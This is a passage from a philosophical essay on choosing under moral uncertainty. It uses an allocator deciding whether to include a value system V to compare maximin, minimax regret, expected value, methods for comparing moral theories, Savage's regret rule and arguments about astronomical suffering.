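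The same questions count against using maximin to exclude V. Exclusion raises the worst outcome by 30 points, from −100 to −70, but lowers the best outcome by 60, from +80 to +20. This would be justified only if each point mattered more between the worst outcomes than between the best ones. That could be true if an outcome of −100 crossed a moral line that −70 didn't, but −70 already represents the destruction of the great good.

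Sunstein also warns that avoiding worst cases can mean losing what he calls miracles, which are extraordinarily good outcomes with a low or unknown probability. Eliminating the worst outcomes of artificial intelligence, for example, could also eliminate enormous gains in health and safety. If theory B is true, V's projects are a miracle in this sense, and under a rule that considers only worst cases, losing them matters only when it makes an option's worst outcome worse.

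Preventing one worst case can also leave people exposed to other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes whose probabilities nobody knows, along with less severe hazards with probabilities of up to 90%. If it follows maximin, it might spend everything on preventing the catastrophes and have nothing left for the less severe but very likely hazards. An allocator could similarly spend so much on keeping V out that it couldn't protect anyone from the groups it let in.

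He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He is willing to accept that people may end up taking too many precautions. This is good advice when one option is clearly the precaution, but it is less useful to the allocator, which has no such option.

A more moderate approach is to require a minimum and then do as well as possible above it. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which most people preferred to distribute goods this way rather than maximise the average or help the worst off as much as possible. If the allocator won't accept any outcome below −40, V's share has to be between 20% and 50%. Within that range, 50% has the highest expected value if the credence in theory A is below 5/9, and 20% does if it is higher. The allocator needs to know only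 which side of 5/9 its credence is on, and a mistake can't lead to an outcome below −40. But it has to choose the minimum carefully, because a minimum of −20 permits only the one-third share and no share satisfies a higher one.

### Ignoring the evidence

Maximin can prevent the allocator from using evidence about which theory is true, even though the allocator would presumably want to use any it could find. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policymaker who must decide what fraction of a population should receive a new policy. The data contain normally distributed random errors, and even unlimited data might not show whether the new policy is better than the status quo. For example, a government might have results from other countries but not know how similar those countries are to its own.

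They prove that keeping the status quo whatever the data show is optimal under maximin if two conditions hold:

- The new policy might be no better than the status quo.
- The status quo's worst possible result is just as bad when we consider only the situations in which it is at least as good as the new policy.

Keeping the status quo guarantees at least its worst result, and no way of using the data can guarantee more, because switching can't help in the situations where the new policy is no better. Ignoring the data isn't always the only optimal choice, though. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both options can be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically optimal under maximin, including rules that use the data.

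The theorem doesn't apply to V as the table describes it. If exclusion is the status quo, its worst result, −70, happens only on theory B, where inclusion is better. On theory A, where exclusion is better, exclusion is worth +20. The theorem doesn't apply if inclusion is the status quo either, because inclusion is worth −100 only on theory A, where exclusion is better.

Suppose a long period of reflection would identify the true theory 90% of the time. If the allocator followed the result of that reflection, the expected outcome would be 8 if theory A is true and 65 if theory B is true. Both are much better than the −20 that the one-third share guarantees, so under maximin the allocator should follow the result.

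The result changes if the allocator ignores the good lost by excluding V and gives exclusion a value of 0 on both theories. Following the same evidence is then worth −10 on theory A, because there is a 10% chance of including V by mistake. Even if reflection were right 99.9% of the time, following it would be worth −0.1 on theory A, which is still less than the 0 guaranteed by exclusion. Maximin would therefore exclude V however strong the evidence for theory B became, unless the evidence could never be wrong.

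## Can one moral theory's catastrophe be measured against another's?

Maximin excludes V because −100 is lower than −70. But the −100 comes from theory A and the −70 from theory B, and we have not yet justified putting them on the same scale. That requires an *intertheoretic comparison*, a judgement of how much is at stake on one moral theory compared with another. If nobody can compare A and B this way, the allocator can't say which of its two possible mistakes would be worse.

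### Why theories have no common unit

A moral theory ranks options, including gambles, and we can turn its ranking into numbers. Suppose that, on theory A, giving V half the resources is as good as tossing a fair coin between inclusion and exclusion. The half share is then midway between the other two, so we can score the three options −100, −40 and +20. But scores of 0, 1 and 2 or −1,000, −400 and +200 would describe the same ranking equally well.

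Economists have the same difficulty when they compare the strength of different people's preferences. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that people's preferences alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea is twice as great for Alice as the difference between beer and vodka is for Bob.

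Some comparisons nonetheless seem easy. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only human welfare and one that counts the welfare of all sentient creatures. The two agree about every choice that affects only humans. This suggests that saving a human life is worth the same under both, and that more is at stake under the second when a choice also affects animals.

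Other comparisons seem meaningless. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney imagines someone who must decide whether to kill one person to save five. She gives equal credence to classical utilitarianism and to an absolutist theory that forbids killing the innocent. To weigh the two, she would have to know how many saved lives equal the wrongness of one killing. If someone told her the answer was seven, it is hard to see how anyone could show that it wasn't six or twelve.

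### Levels and units

Decision rules differ in how much comparison between theories they need. MacAskill and colleagues distinguish comparing units from comparing levels. Comparing units means relating the size of a gap between two options on one theory to the size of a gap on another. Comparing levels means judging whether an outcome on one theory is better or worse than an outcome on another. Units can be comparable when levels are not, just as two thermometers with degrees of the same size but different, unknown zero points can show which of two rooms warmed up more, but not which is hotter.

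Maximin needs levels, because it asks which of two worst outcomes is lower. Minimax regret needs only units, because regrets are gaps. Changing the numbers for V shows the difference:

| | Worst outcome: include / exclude | Maximin | Largest regret: include / exclude | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | −100 / −70 | Exclude | 120 / 150 | Include |
| Both of B's values lowered by 40 | −100 / −110 | Include | 120 / 150 | Include |
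| Both of A's values doubled | −200 / −70 | Exclude | 240 / 150 | Exclude |

Neither change affects what A or B recommends. Lowering B's values moves its zero point, which reverses the recommendation of maximin but leaves every regret unchanged. Doubling A's values changes the size of its unit, which reverses the recommendation of minimax regret. Maximin's recommendation stays the same after the doubling only because A's worst outcome was already the lower of the two. If we divided A's values by ten instead, its worst outcome would be −10, and maximin would recommend including V.

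The share that maximin gives V is just as sensitive, rising from one third with the original numbers to about 48% when we subtract 40 from B's values. Expected value, like minimax regret, requires only that the theories' units be comparable. Inclusion still has the higher expected value when the credence in theory A is below 5/9, wherever we put B's zero point. Doubling A's values lowers that threshold to 5/13, or about 0.38.

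This is a reason to prefer rules that compare gaps. MacAskill and colleagues don't try to compare levels, and most of the methods below would give the allocator at best a common unit.

### Equalising ranges

In 2000, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best available option as equally good, and every theory's worst as equally bad. Suppose one theory scores three options 10, 9 and 0, and an equally credible theory scores them 0, 90 and 100. If we add up the raw scores, the third option wins with 100 points to the second option's 99. Lockhart's rule shrinks the second theory's scores to 0, 9 and 10. The second option, which is nearly the best on both theories, then wins with 18 points to the others' 10 each.

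Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that the rule is arbitrary, because we could just as well equalise the gap between the best option and the average one. He adds that the rule can produce inconsistent comparisons and lead people to choose one course of action when another is better on every theory.

Lockhart defends his rule as a kind of fairness, like that of an election that counts every vote equally, however strongly the voters feel. MacAskill and colleagues think this defence fails if there is a fact about how two theories compare, because it isn't unfair to a theory to say that it has little at stake. If there is no such fact, though, they think it reasonable to give equally credible theories an equal say. In that case, inconsistent comparisons also matter less, since the rule is no longer meant to describe how the theories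 compare.

But they deny that equal ranges give theories an equal say. Their example applies Lockhart's rule across all conceivable choices, not just the one at hand. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong, and lying is absolutely wrong. If the ranges are equal, a single lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion people living in agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore mustn't lie to a murderer who has come for her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only one in a hundred million.

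### Equalising variances

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead propose equalising the theories' variance, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. Under the absolutist theory, every option scores near the top or the bottom, so the scores are very spread out for their range. Under the utilitarian theory, most options score near the middle and only a few are extreme. Giving both theories the same variance shrinks the absolutist range, so Sophie's lie counts for less.

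We can justify using variance by considering a theory on which all options are equally good. Such a theory can never affect a decision, so we can measure any theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. This distance is proportional to the square root of the variance, so theories with the same variance have the same influence.

One difficulty is that variance depends on how we count the options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two theories each have a variance of 54 across four options. If we split one option into two that differ in no important way, the variances become about 59 and 66, and the second theory loses influence. They propose giving each option a weight, which its parts share when we split it. This solves the splitting problem, but someone still has to choose the weights.

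*Statistical normalization methods* grew out of a wider search for a principled way to put theories on one scale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by another participant, says that "in a certain sense, this work failed", and that no efficient method of this kind is immune to lying unless one party dictates the result. MacAskill and colleagues answer a similar worry about voting rules by pointing out that theories aren't agents and can't misreport their rankings, but V's followers are agents who can misreport theirs.

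### Two opposed options always tie

Neither method can tell the allocator which catastrophe is worse. Inclusion and exclusion are 120 points apart on theory A and 150 points apart on theory B, and equalising the ranges simply makes these gaps the same. Equalising the variances does so too. On theory A, the mean of the two options is −40 and each is 60 points from it. On theory B, the mean is 5 and each is 75 points from it. If we measure each option from its theory's mean and divide by these distances, we get this table:

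| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Include V | −1 | +1 |
| Exclude V | +1 | −1 |

Both options now have the same worst outcome and the same largest regret, so neither maximin nor minimax regret can choose between them. The original numbers make no difference, so the new table would be the same even if including V were worth minus a million on theory A. Whenever two theories disagree about two options, these methods assume that the two mistakes are equally bad, but the allocator wanted to find out whether they are.

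Maximising expected value then means following whichever theory is more credible, so both methods become equivalent to My Favourite Theory and share its faults. In Gustafsson's example of the agent who expects a new argument, the options differ by 1 on the more credible theory and by 3 on its rival. Both methods treat these gaps as equal, so they recommend the same plan as My Favourite Theory, even though another plan is better in expectation on both theories.

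A third option can break the tie, even if nobody wants to choose it. Equalising the theories across all conceivable options, as in Sophie's case, can also avoid the tie, but MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this method because it is hard to apply. The allocator would need to know where including V ranks among everything that anyone could ever do.

### Comparing through shared content

Equalising can also distort comparisons that seemed easy. Take an empty world, a world with 100 humans, and a world with 100 humans and 800 animals, each animal worth half as much as a human. These worlds are worth 0, 100 and 100 if only humans count, and 0, 100 and 500 if animals count too. Equalising the ranges divides the second set of values by five, giving 0, 20 and 100. The humans are now worth only a fifth as much on the second theory as on the first, even though the two theories agree about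 the value of humans.

Tarsney avoids this by looking at what the theories have in common. His character Clara is sure that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is good in itself. On one theory only pleasure counts, and on the other a unit of beauty is worth as much as a unit of pleasure. Since Clara has no doubts about pleasure, it can serve as the common unit. She counts pleasure in full and multiplies beauty by her credence in the second theory.

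Suppose she can produce either 10 units of pleasure, or 6 units of pleasure and 8 of beauty. If her credence in the second theory is 0.4, the mixed option is worth 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so she should choose pure pleasure. At a credence of 0.6, the mixed option is worth 10.8, so she should choose it instead.

Two theories with nothing in common can sometimes be compared through a third. If Clara also has some credence in a theory that values both pleasure and knowledge, she can use its exchange rate between the two to compare a theory that values only pleasure with one that values only knowledge.

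This could work for V. Suppose V's followers want to fill galaxies with digital people who are always happy but never free to change their lives. Theories A and B agree about how good ordinary free lives are and differ only on whether these unfree lives are terrible or wonderful. The allocator can then use ordinary free lives as the unit for measuring both mistakes. Wrongly including V might be as bad as losing 120 billion such lives, and wrongly excluding it as bad as losing 150 billion. If theory A is instead a religious view on which V's projects are blasphemous, the two theories may have no unit in common.

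Even if theories A and B share a unit of value, that alone doesn't let the allocator compare levels of value between them. To use maximin, the allocator would also need a reason to treat some outcome under theory A as exactly as good as some outcome under theory B, such as a reason to give an empty universe the same value under both.

MacAskill and colleagues object that the comparisons can contradict each other. Suppose a unit of pleasure equals a unit of knowledge on one theory, a unit of knowledge equals a unit of beauty on another, and a unit of beauty equals two units of pleasure on a third. If each good has the same value on every theory that includes it, a unit of pleasure is worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney answers that anyone with these beliefs must have some explanation of why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this begs the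 question, because a sceptic denies that we need any beliefs about how theories compare.

Tarsney claims only that comparison is sometimes possible, which is his best defence. Clara has no doubts about the value of pleasure, so she would need a special reason to think that value changes if beauty matters too. He accepts that such reasons exist. For example, pleasure might be objectively good on one theory, but good on the other only because people happen to value it. The allocator would therefore have to check that A and B value ordinary lives for similar reasons, not just that both value them.

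### Denying that theories can be compared

Sceptics say that all or nearly all comparisons of value between moral theories are meaningless. Their most general argument is that a theory is only a ranking of options, and a ranking doesn't fix the size of a unit of value. If they are right, doubling one theory's values doesn't change the theory, and a decision rule whose verdict changes as a result has no basis.

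The main objection to this argument is that it would rule out even the comparison between the two versions of utilitarianism. It would also make ordinary remarks meaningless, such as that James considers extramarital sex a minor wrong and Jane considers it an abomination. A sceptic can answer that such remarks are only about rank. James may rank extramarital sex as less wrong than lying, and Jane may rank it as more wrong. MacAskill and colleagues reply that rank can't explain why hedging so often seems sensible. Someone who thinks that eating factory-farmed chicken is probably fine, but might be gravely wrong, has a reason to avoid it only if the possible wrong is large compared with what she would give up.

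They also think a moral theory is more than a ranking of options. Ursula used to think that wrongful acts were ten times as bad as wrongful omissions, and now thinks they are equally bad. She might have concluded that omissions are worse than she thought, and may be horrified by all the times she let people die. Or she might have concluded that wrongful acts aren't as bad as she thought, and feel less inclined to blame people who have killed. Both views rank options in the same way, but the stakes are higher on the first.

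MacAskill and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the strength of a moral reason is a real quantity, like mass. We can make sense of a universe in which everything has twice the mass, with all the ratios unchanged. A theory could likewise have a version with twice the stakes. This would make comparisons meaningful, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the quantity. They suggest spreading one's credence over versions of a theory with different stakes. If the allocator thinks the original and doubled versions of theory A are equally likely, A's average gap is 180, and inclusion has the higher expected value when the credence in theory A is below about 0.45.

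That suggestion doesn't work with minimax regret, which ignores credences and so provides no weights for averaging the versions. Someone using minimax regret would have to consider each version of A and B separately, and whichever theory had the version with the highest stakes would determine the choice.

If the sceptics are right about A and B, the allocator can still reject any option that is worse than another on both theories. It can also follow the more credible theory, or use the Nash bargaining solution. But it can't exclude V on the grounds that atrocities would be worse than losing the great good.

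### Catastrophe as a common category

The allocator might try to do without a common scale by using each theory's own standard of what is intolerable. For example, any share for V above 40% might be intolerable on theory A, and any share below 25% might be intolerable on theory B. Every share from 25% to 40% is then tolerable on both. Finding this range doesn't require comparing the theories, because each limit depends only on one theory's ranking.

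This advice is useful when the tolerable shares overlap. If theory A's limit were 10%, every share would be intolerable on at least one theory. The allocator could then say that all the options are equally catastrophic, but that would compare levels, since it assumes that what is intolerable on A is as bad as what is intolerable on B.

Sorting outcomes into categories also discards information. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes a choice between three options, which are donating $5,000 to a malaria charity, donating $4,999, or bombing a school. A theory that only ranks these options can't represent the third as much worse than the second, and the paper suggests that it may never be rational to give such a theory any credence. Adding a category for catastrophes would separate the bombing from the donations, but it wouldn't distinguish bombing one school from bombing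 a thousand.

The same thing happens with V. If theory A's limit is 40%, shares of 41% and 100% are both simply intolerable on A. Suppose the allocator can give V only 41% or nothing. Each option is intolerable on one theory, so the categories give no reason to prefer either. They leave out that 41% is only just over A's limit and that giving V nothing is the worst possible outcome on theory B. The allocator knows both facts without comparing the theories.

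*The Hard Problem* suggests a middle course, using a range of numbers when no single number is correct. The latitude of Chile, for example, spans 17° to 56° South. The allocator might similarly be able to say only that a point on theory A is worth between half and twice as much as a point on theory B. A's gap is then between 60 and 240, and B's is 150, so minimax regret gives no definite answer. But expected value favours inclusion throughout this range if the credence in theory A is below about 0.38, and exclusion if it is above about 0.71. In either case, the allocator can decide with only a very rough comparison of the two theories.

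## What does minimising the greatest regret recommend?

An allocator that can compare gaps in value but not levels has a reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin. According to Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the statistician Abraham Wald wanted a way to choose without probabilities and proposed minimising the largest possible loss, which is equivalent to maximin. In a 1951 review of Wald's work, Savage stated the rule in terms of how far each option falls short of the best one available, which is minimax regret. Wald called this version Savage's invention and was tentatively sympathetic to it. Savage had thought the idea was Wald's, because the two rules coincide in the problems Wald considered typical, where the best available option always has zero loss.

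For an option *f* and a theory *i*, the formula is

regret of *f* on *i* = (value on *i* of the best available option) − (value on *i* of *f*)

For V, this gives:

| | Regret if theory A is true | Regret if theory B is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include V | 20 − (−100) = 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Exclude V | 0 | 80 − (−70) = 150 | 150 |

The rule therefore includes V, which maximin excluded.

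Savage thought Wald's maximin rule untenable for statistics because it can make evidence useless. Suppose you own a ladder that might be defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1 whatever its condition. Using it has a payoff of −10 if it is defective and 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, you replace the ladder whatever any test shows, because every other plan risks a worse payoff. Under the regret rule, you consider that replacing a sound ladder has a regret of 2 and using a defective one has a regret of 9. If a free test is right 90% of the time, following it has an expected regret of at most 0.9, so you follow it.

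The same change helps with V in the case where exclusion is worth 0 on both theories and maximin excludes V however strong the fallible evidence for including it. Acting on the result of a period of reflection that is right 90% of the time has an expected regret of 10 on theory A and 8 on theory B. Exclusion has a regret of 80 on theory B, so an allocator who minimises the greatest regret follows the evidence.

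### A hidden assumption of equal odds

With two options and two theories, minimax regret chooses the option whose values under the two theories have the higher total. The totals are −20 for including V and −50 for excluding it, so it recommends inclusion. Minimax regret needs no credences, but here it makes the same choice as maximising expected value with a credence of 0.5 in each theory, even when the allocator has good reason to think one theory is more likely. An allocator following it would include V even if 99% sure of theory A, when the expected value is −98.2 for inclusion and 19.1 for exclusion.

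Savage saw this difficulty and thought a categorical defence of the rule was impossible. He imagined someone in the early 1950s offering an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. Most people would gladly have bet against that, but under minimax regret they would toss a coin to decide whether to accept.

He thought the rule acceptable in practice when the largest regret it allows is small compared with the losses the alternatives might bring. Someone who follows it can then tell a critic with a different hunch that the choice can't lead to a large loss, whatever happens. An allocator that includes V can't say this, because it risks a regret of 120 to avoid one of 150. Drawing lots or dividing the resources could lower the greatest regret to about 67, which might still be a disaster.

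### Is a lost paradise as bad as a created hell?

Minimising the greatest regret recommends including V because regret counts forgone good as fully as harm. If theory B is true, excluding V carries a regret of 150 points, of which 80 are good that V would have produced and 70 are harm. If theory A is true, including V carries a regret of 120 points, of which only 20 are forgone good.

Suppose one allocator leaves a galaxy empty when the galaxy could have held a paradise worth +100, and another creates a hell worth −100 in a galaxy that could have been left empty. Each allocator has a regret of 100.

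Total utilitarians would call these mistakes equally bad, because they count a loss of 100 points the same wherever it falls on the scale. Most people also make such trades in their own lives, as when a patient accepts months of painful treatment for happy years afterwards.

Writers who give priority to preventing suffering commonly disagree, because the hell has victims who are desperate for it to end, while nobody exists in the empty galaxy to miss anything. They may also deny that joy for some beings can make up for agony in others. The patient's choice isn't a counterexample to this, because the same person bears the pain and enjoys the later years.

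Part of this disagreement is about the values in the table rather than the rule. Someone who thinks atrocities are worse than the table suggests can lower theory A's score for including V. If that score falls below −130, the largest regret of inclusion exceeds 150 and the rule excludes V. But theory B's score already reflects how much the great good matters if B is true. An allocator that accepts that score but gives the lost good less weight is not judging exclusion by B's own standards.

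It might do so anyway, perhaps because it thinks causing harm is worse than failing to provide a benefit. Suppose it counts each point of forgone good as only a fraction *w* of a point of harm. The largest regrets are then:

- Include V: 100 + 20*w*
- Exclude V: 70 + 80*w*

These are equal when *w* is 1/2. The allocator therefore includes V if forgone good matters more than half as much as harm, and excludes V if forgone good matters less than that. It doesn't need an exact exchange rate between happiness and suffering. When *w* is 0, the rule compares 100 with 70 and agrees with maximin.

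With this adjustment, each theory's zero point matters again, because the allocator has to separate harm from forgone good. If we lower both of B's values by 40, the largest regrets become 100 + 20*w* and 110 + 40*w*, and the rule recommends including V whatever *w* is.

### An option nobody takes

Suppose someone proposes a harsher ban that also forbids V's followers from pursuing small versions of their projects with what they already own. This ban is worth +80 if theory A is true and −150 if theory B is true.

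| | Value on A / B | Regret on A / B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include V | −100 / +80 | 180 / 0 | 180 |
| Exclude V | +20 / −70 | 60 / 150 | 150 |
| Harsher ban | +80 / −150 | 0 / 230 | 230 |

The rule now excludes V. Adding the harsher ban as an option has reversed the rule's choice between inclusion and exclusion, even though the ban has the largest regret of the three and isn't selected. Inclusion would still win against either alternative alone. Its greatest regret would be 120 compared with 150 for exclusion, and 180 compared with 230 for the harsher ban.

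This result violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. In the version Stewart discusses, an option that is acceptable on a list must remain acceptable on any shorter list that still includes it. Exclusion is acceptable among the three options, but not after the allocator removes the harsher ban. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection, and Savage compared the reversal to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken.

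The reversal happens even if the allocator learns nothing from the proposal of the harsher ban. An added option can sometimes matter because it carries information. For example, if people who know V's followers well propose the harsher ban, the allocator might become more confident in theory A.

It doesn't help here to ignore options that are worse than another on one theory and no better on the rest, although doing so fixed the anti-utopia baseline in bargaining. The harsher ban remains an option because it is the best one if theory A is true.

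Another possible repair is to compare the options two at a time and choose the one that wins every comparison, which here is inclusion. But with only two theories, this amounts to adding up the values again, as if the theories were equally likely. With three theories, there may be no winner. Suppose option X scores 3, 2 and 0 on the three theories, Y scores 0, 3 and 2, and Z scores 2, 0 and 3. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, because in each comparison the winner's largest regret is 2 and the loser's is 3.

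### What the violation buys

Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951; later a 1954 book chapter) examines the axioms behind rules for choosing without probabilities. This is useful because each of the common rules lacks some attractive property.

Maximin passes the test that minimax regret fails, since an option's worst outcome doesn't depend on what else is available. But its recommendation can change because of facts that are irrelevant to the choice. Suppose astronomers discover a civilisation that the allocator can't affect, and that is neutral on theory A and a disaster worth −40 on theory B. The discovery lowers the value of both options on theory B by 40, which switches maximin's recommendation from exclusion to inclusion but leaves the regrets unchanged.

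Treating the theories as equally likely avoids both problems. However, its advice can change when the allocator counts two versions of theory A separately.

| | Unselected options don't matter | Facts the choice can't affect don't matter | Splitting a theory doesn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes | No | Yes |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equal odds | Yes | Yes | No |

Expected value meets all three conditions if the versions of a theory share its credence. Savage observes that a person who could rank options consistently, without violating a basic principle of rational choice, would in effect have assigned probabilities. He thinks this limits the force of Chernoff's objection. As far as he knew, advocates of minimax regret claimed only that it is a useful rule of thumb when people can't say which option is best, not that it selects the best option. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms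 for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses violations of the axiom to identify ambiguity. If adding an option changes a person's choice among the others, that is a sign that they find the probabilities unclear.

A more direct defence is that regret should depend on what was possible. A sailor who rescues one person from a sinking ship has nothing to regret if no one could have done more, but much to regret if an empty lifeboat was within reach. The harsher ban shows that the future could have been worth +80 on theory A, so including V wastes a bigger opportunity than it seemed to.

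This explains why the regret of inclusion rises by 60, but it doesn't explain the reversal. If theory A is true, exclusion misses the same opportunity, so its regret on A also rises by 60. That increase has no effect because the rule uses only each option's largest regret, and exclusion's largest regret is on theory B. Someone can accept that regret depends on the available options and still object to counting the missed opportunity against inclusion alone.

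The reversal makes more sense as a compromise. Savage describes a banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken, learns that goose is also available and settles on duck. The members' tastes haven't changed, but those who love goose now give up more by accepting chicken. Similarly, if the allocator is mediating between supporters of A and B, A's supporters have more to give up once the harsher ban is an option. The reversal also means that whoever writes the list of options can influence the result.

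### From jurors to moral theories

Savage developed this idea into a rule for groups. His model is a jury whose members share the same values but disagree about the facts. Each member's loss is how much worse they estimate the group's choice to be than the option they think best. The group chooses the option that makes the largest of these losses as small as possible. If that loss is small, no member will think the group has made a serious mistake.

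The rule used here for V replaces the jurors with moral theories, an approach few philosophers have developed. The main chapters of the book by MacAskill and colleagues cover expected value, voting methods and comparisons between theories, while Kaczmarek and colleagues consider splitting resources in proportion to credence.

Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, argue that any rational procedure for a one-off decision is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the theories' values. If they are right, minimax regret isn't rational. Choosing inclusion from the original two options requires that 150 times B's weight be at least 120 times A's weight. Choosing exclusion from the three options requires the opposite, so unless the two amounts are equal, the weights would have to change with the list of options. Their argument relies on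 a theorem of Harsanyi's that assumes the decision-maker can rank options consistently. A defender of minimax regret can reply that the allocator has no such ranking.

One weakness of the jury comparison is that jurors who share values can measure their losses on one scale, but A and B may have no common unit for theirs.

### A truth that nobody may learn

Savage disliked the word "regret" because it sounds emotional and suggests that the chooser will eventually discover the loss. He used "loss" to mean the size of the mistake, whether or not anyone finds out. This definition suits the choice about V, since people may never learn which theory is true.

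Minimising the greatest regret differs from trying to avoid remorse, which would probably favour exclusion. An allocator that included V could see what V's followers had built and might come to think it monstrous, but one that excluded V would see no sign of the great good that never came about.

The lack of a final answer does weaken Savage's practical case for the rule, which is that easily gathered evidence often makes the largest regret small. In his example, Peter is certain that 55% of voters supported a measure, Paul is certain that 55% opposed it, and they must bet jointly on which side won. If they agree to look at 1,001 randomly chosen ballots and bet on the majority in that sample, the largest loss either expects falls from 0.5 to about 0.0008. Neither has to change his mind to accept the plan, because each expects the ballots to prove him right.

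The two sides in the dispute over V might agree to a long period of moral reflection for the same reason. If each is 90% sure that reflection would support its own theory, supporters of A expect a regret of 12 and supporters of B expect a regret of 15, both far below 120.

However, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti pointed out to Savage that this kind of agreement needn't depend on evidence. Peter and Paul could let a tennis match between them decide the bet. If each thinks he is much the better player, each will again expect only a small loss, but they will learn nothing about the election from the match. Sampling ballots is better than playing tennis because people know how random samples work. Nobody has a comparable account of how often moral reflection finds the truth, so moral reflection might be closer to a tennis match that both sides expect to win.

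The losers may also want to back out. Savage considered this a serious objection, especially when nobody has consulted the group's members, because people can't be expected to honour a disappointing contract they never made. V's followers could raise the same objection to an allocator that had bargained only with an imagined supporter of theory B.

Savage's group rule also ignores how many people hold an opinion, which he called "flagrantly undemocratic". He expected whoever applied it to leave out views that almost all educated people regard as superstition. When applied to moral theories, the rule ignores the allocator's credence in each one, so the allocator has to decide which theories to consider. If the allocator considers a third theory, on which including V is worth −1,000 and excluding V is worth 0, the largest regret of inclusion becomes 1,000 and the rule excludes V, even if the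 allocator thinks the theory has only a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

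## Can a remote chance of vast suffering exclude almost every value system?

Under minimax regret, a moral theory with a one-in-a-million chance of being true can decide what happens to V. Under maximin, an equally remote possibility about the facts can do the same. The most serious is astronomical suffering, or *s-risk*, which means suffering on a scale far beyond all that has existed on Earth. A cautious allocator might reason like this:

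1. Astronomical suffering is the worst thing that could happen.
2. Almost any value system that commands great resources has some chance of producing it.
3. Caution rules out an option if another option has a less terrible worst outcome.
4. So the allocator should leave space unsettled, or give it only to people whose sole aim is to minimise suffering.

People don't need unusual moral views to accept that astronomical suffering is the worst outcome. Total utilitarians, for example, score an empty universe at zero and a universe full of misery far below zero. The premise about caution is maximin. The claim that almost every value system is dangerous is empirical, so it needs evidence.

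### Routes to astronomical suffering

The punitive groups discussed earlier want suffering, but Brian Tomasik describes several ways vast suffering could arise without anyone wanting it in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011).

Vast suffering could come from the spread of wild animals. Many animals have large numbers of offspring, most of which die in pain soon after birth. People who love nature could multiply this suffering by making barren planets habitable or by sending out capsules to seed life elsewhere. Tomasik suspects that computers matter more, because terraforming a planet would take at least thousands of years and he expects human-level digital minds within a few hundred.

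A civilisation with enormous computing power might simulate evolution on many kinds of planet to learn what aliens are like, and the simulated animals might be conscious. Rival powers might plan their strategy by simulating wars against each other in fine detail, which could cause vast suffering even if no real war happened. Large AI systems might also rely on learning algorithms that work enough like pain in animal brains to count as suffering. If those algorithms were profitable, the systems' owners might keep using them.

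Tomasik points out that our descendants would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to be conscious than whatever a random alien civilisation might simulate. A well-intentioned project that filled a galaxy with humanlike minds but got one detail of their happiness wrong could therefore cause more suffering than one whose designers didn't care about minds. This kind of failure is called a *near miss*.

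Tomasik also thinks the largest source of future suffering could be something nobody has imagined yet. His general reason for expecting more suffering is that living things on planets capture only a tiny fraction of their stars' energy. A civilisation that used much more of it could run vastly more minds. Unless suffering among those minds was extremely rare, total suffering would grow, even if the civilisation rescued every wild animal on every other planet.

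### What the 70% estimate covers

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevented. He notes that this figure ignores any compromise between people with different values and counts only suffering, not happiness or anything else that might be good. He accepts that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too, and that some people think this would make up for the suffering.

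The 70% estimate could therefore include futures that most people would consider a great success, such as one in which settlers created a trillion happy people and a billion miserable ones. So it isn't the chance that the future will be bad. It also doesn't show whether V is more dangerous than its rivals. The estimate is one person's rough judgement, but maximin doesn't require a reliable figure.

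### A milder form of caution

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) reaches a similar conclusion using Buchak's method for people who avoid risk, rather than maximin.

In his model, a long happy future is worth 10¹⁹ units and has a one-in-100,000 chance of happening. An equally long miserable future is worth −10¹⁹ and has a one-in-10-million chance. Extinction within a century has a 1% chance and is worth almost nothing by comparison. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a middling future. A donor can make extinction slightly more or slightly less likely, which changes the chances of the other futures in proportion. Making extinction less likely has the higher expected value, mainly because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

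Now suppose the donor is averse to risk and raises probabilities to the power of 1.5. The chance of the happy future shrinks from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million. The chance of avoiding the miserable future also shrinks, which in effect raises the chance of misery to about one in 6.7 million. Misery now has almost five times the weight of happiness, so the donor's best option is to hasten extinction. If the happy future had a one-in-10,000 chance, the same donor would try to prevent extinction.

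This is only moderate caution. A birdwatcher with the same attitude would value seeing 35 new species for certain about as much as an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Pettigrew doesn't recommend extinction. He expects many readers to treat his result as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he remains agnostic.

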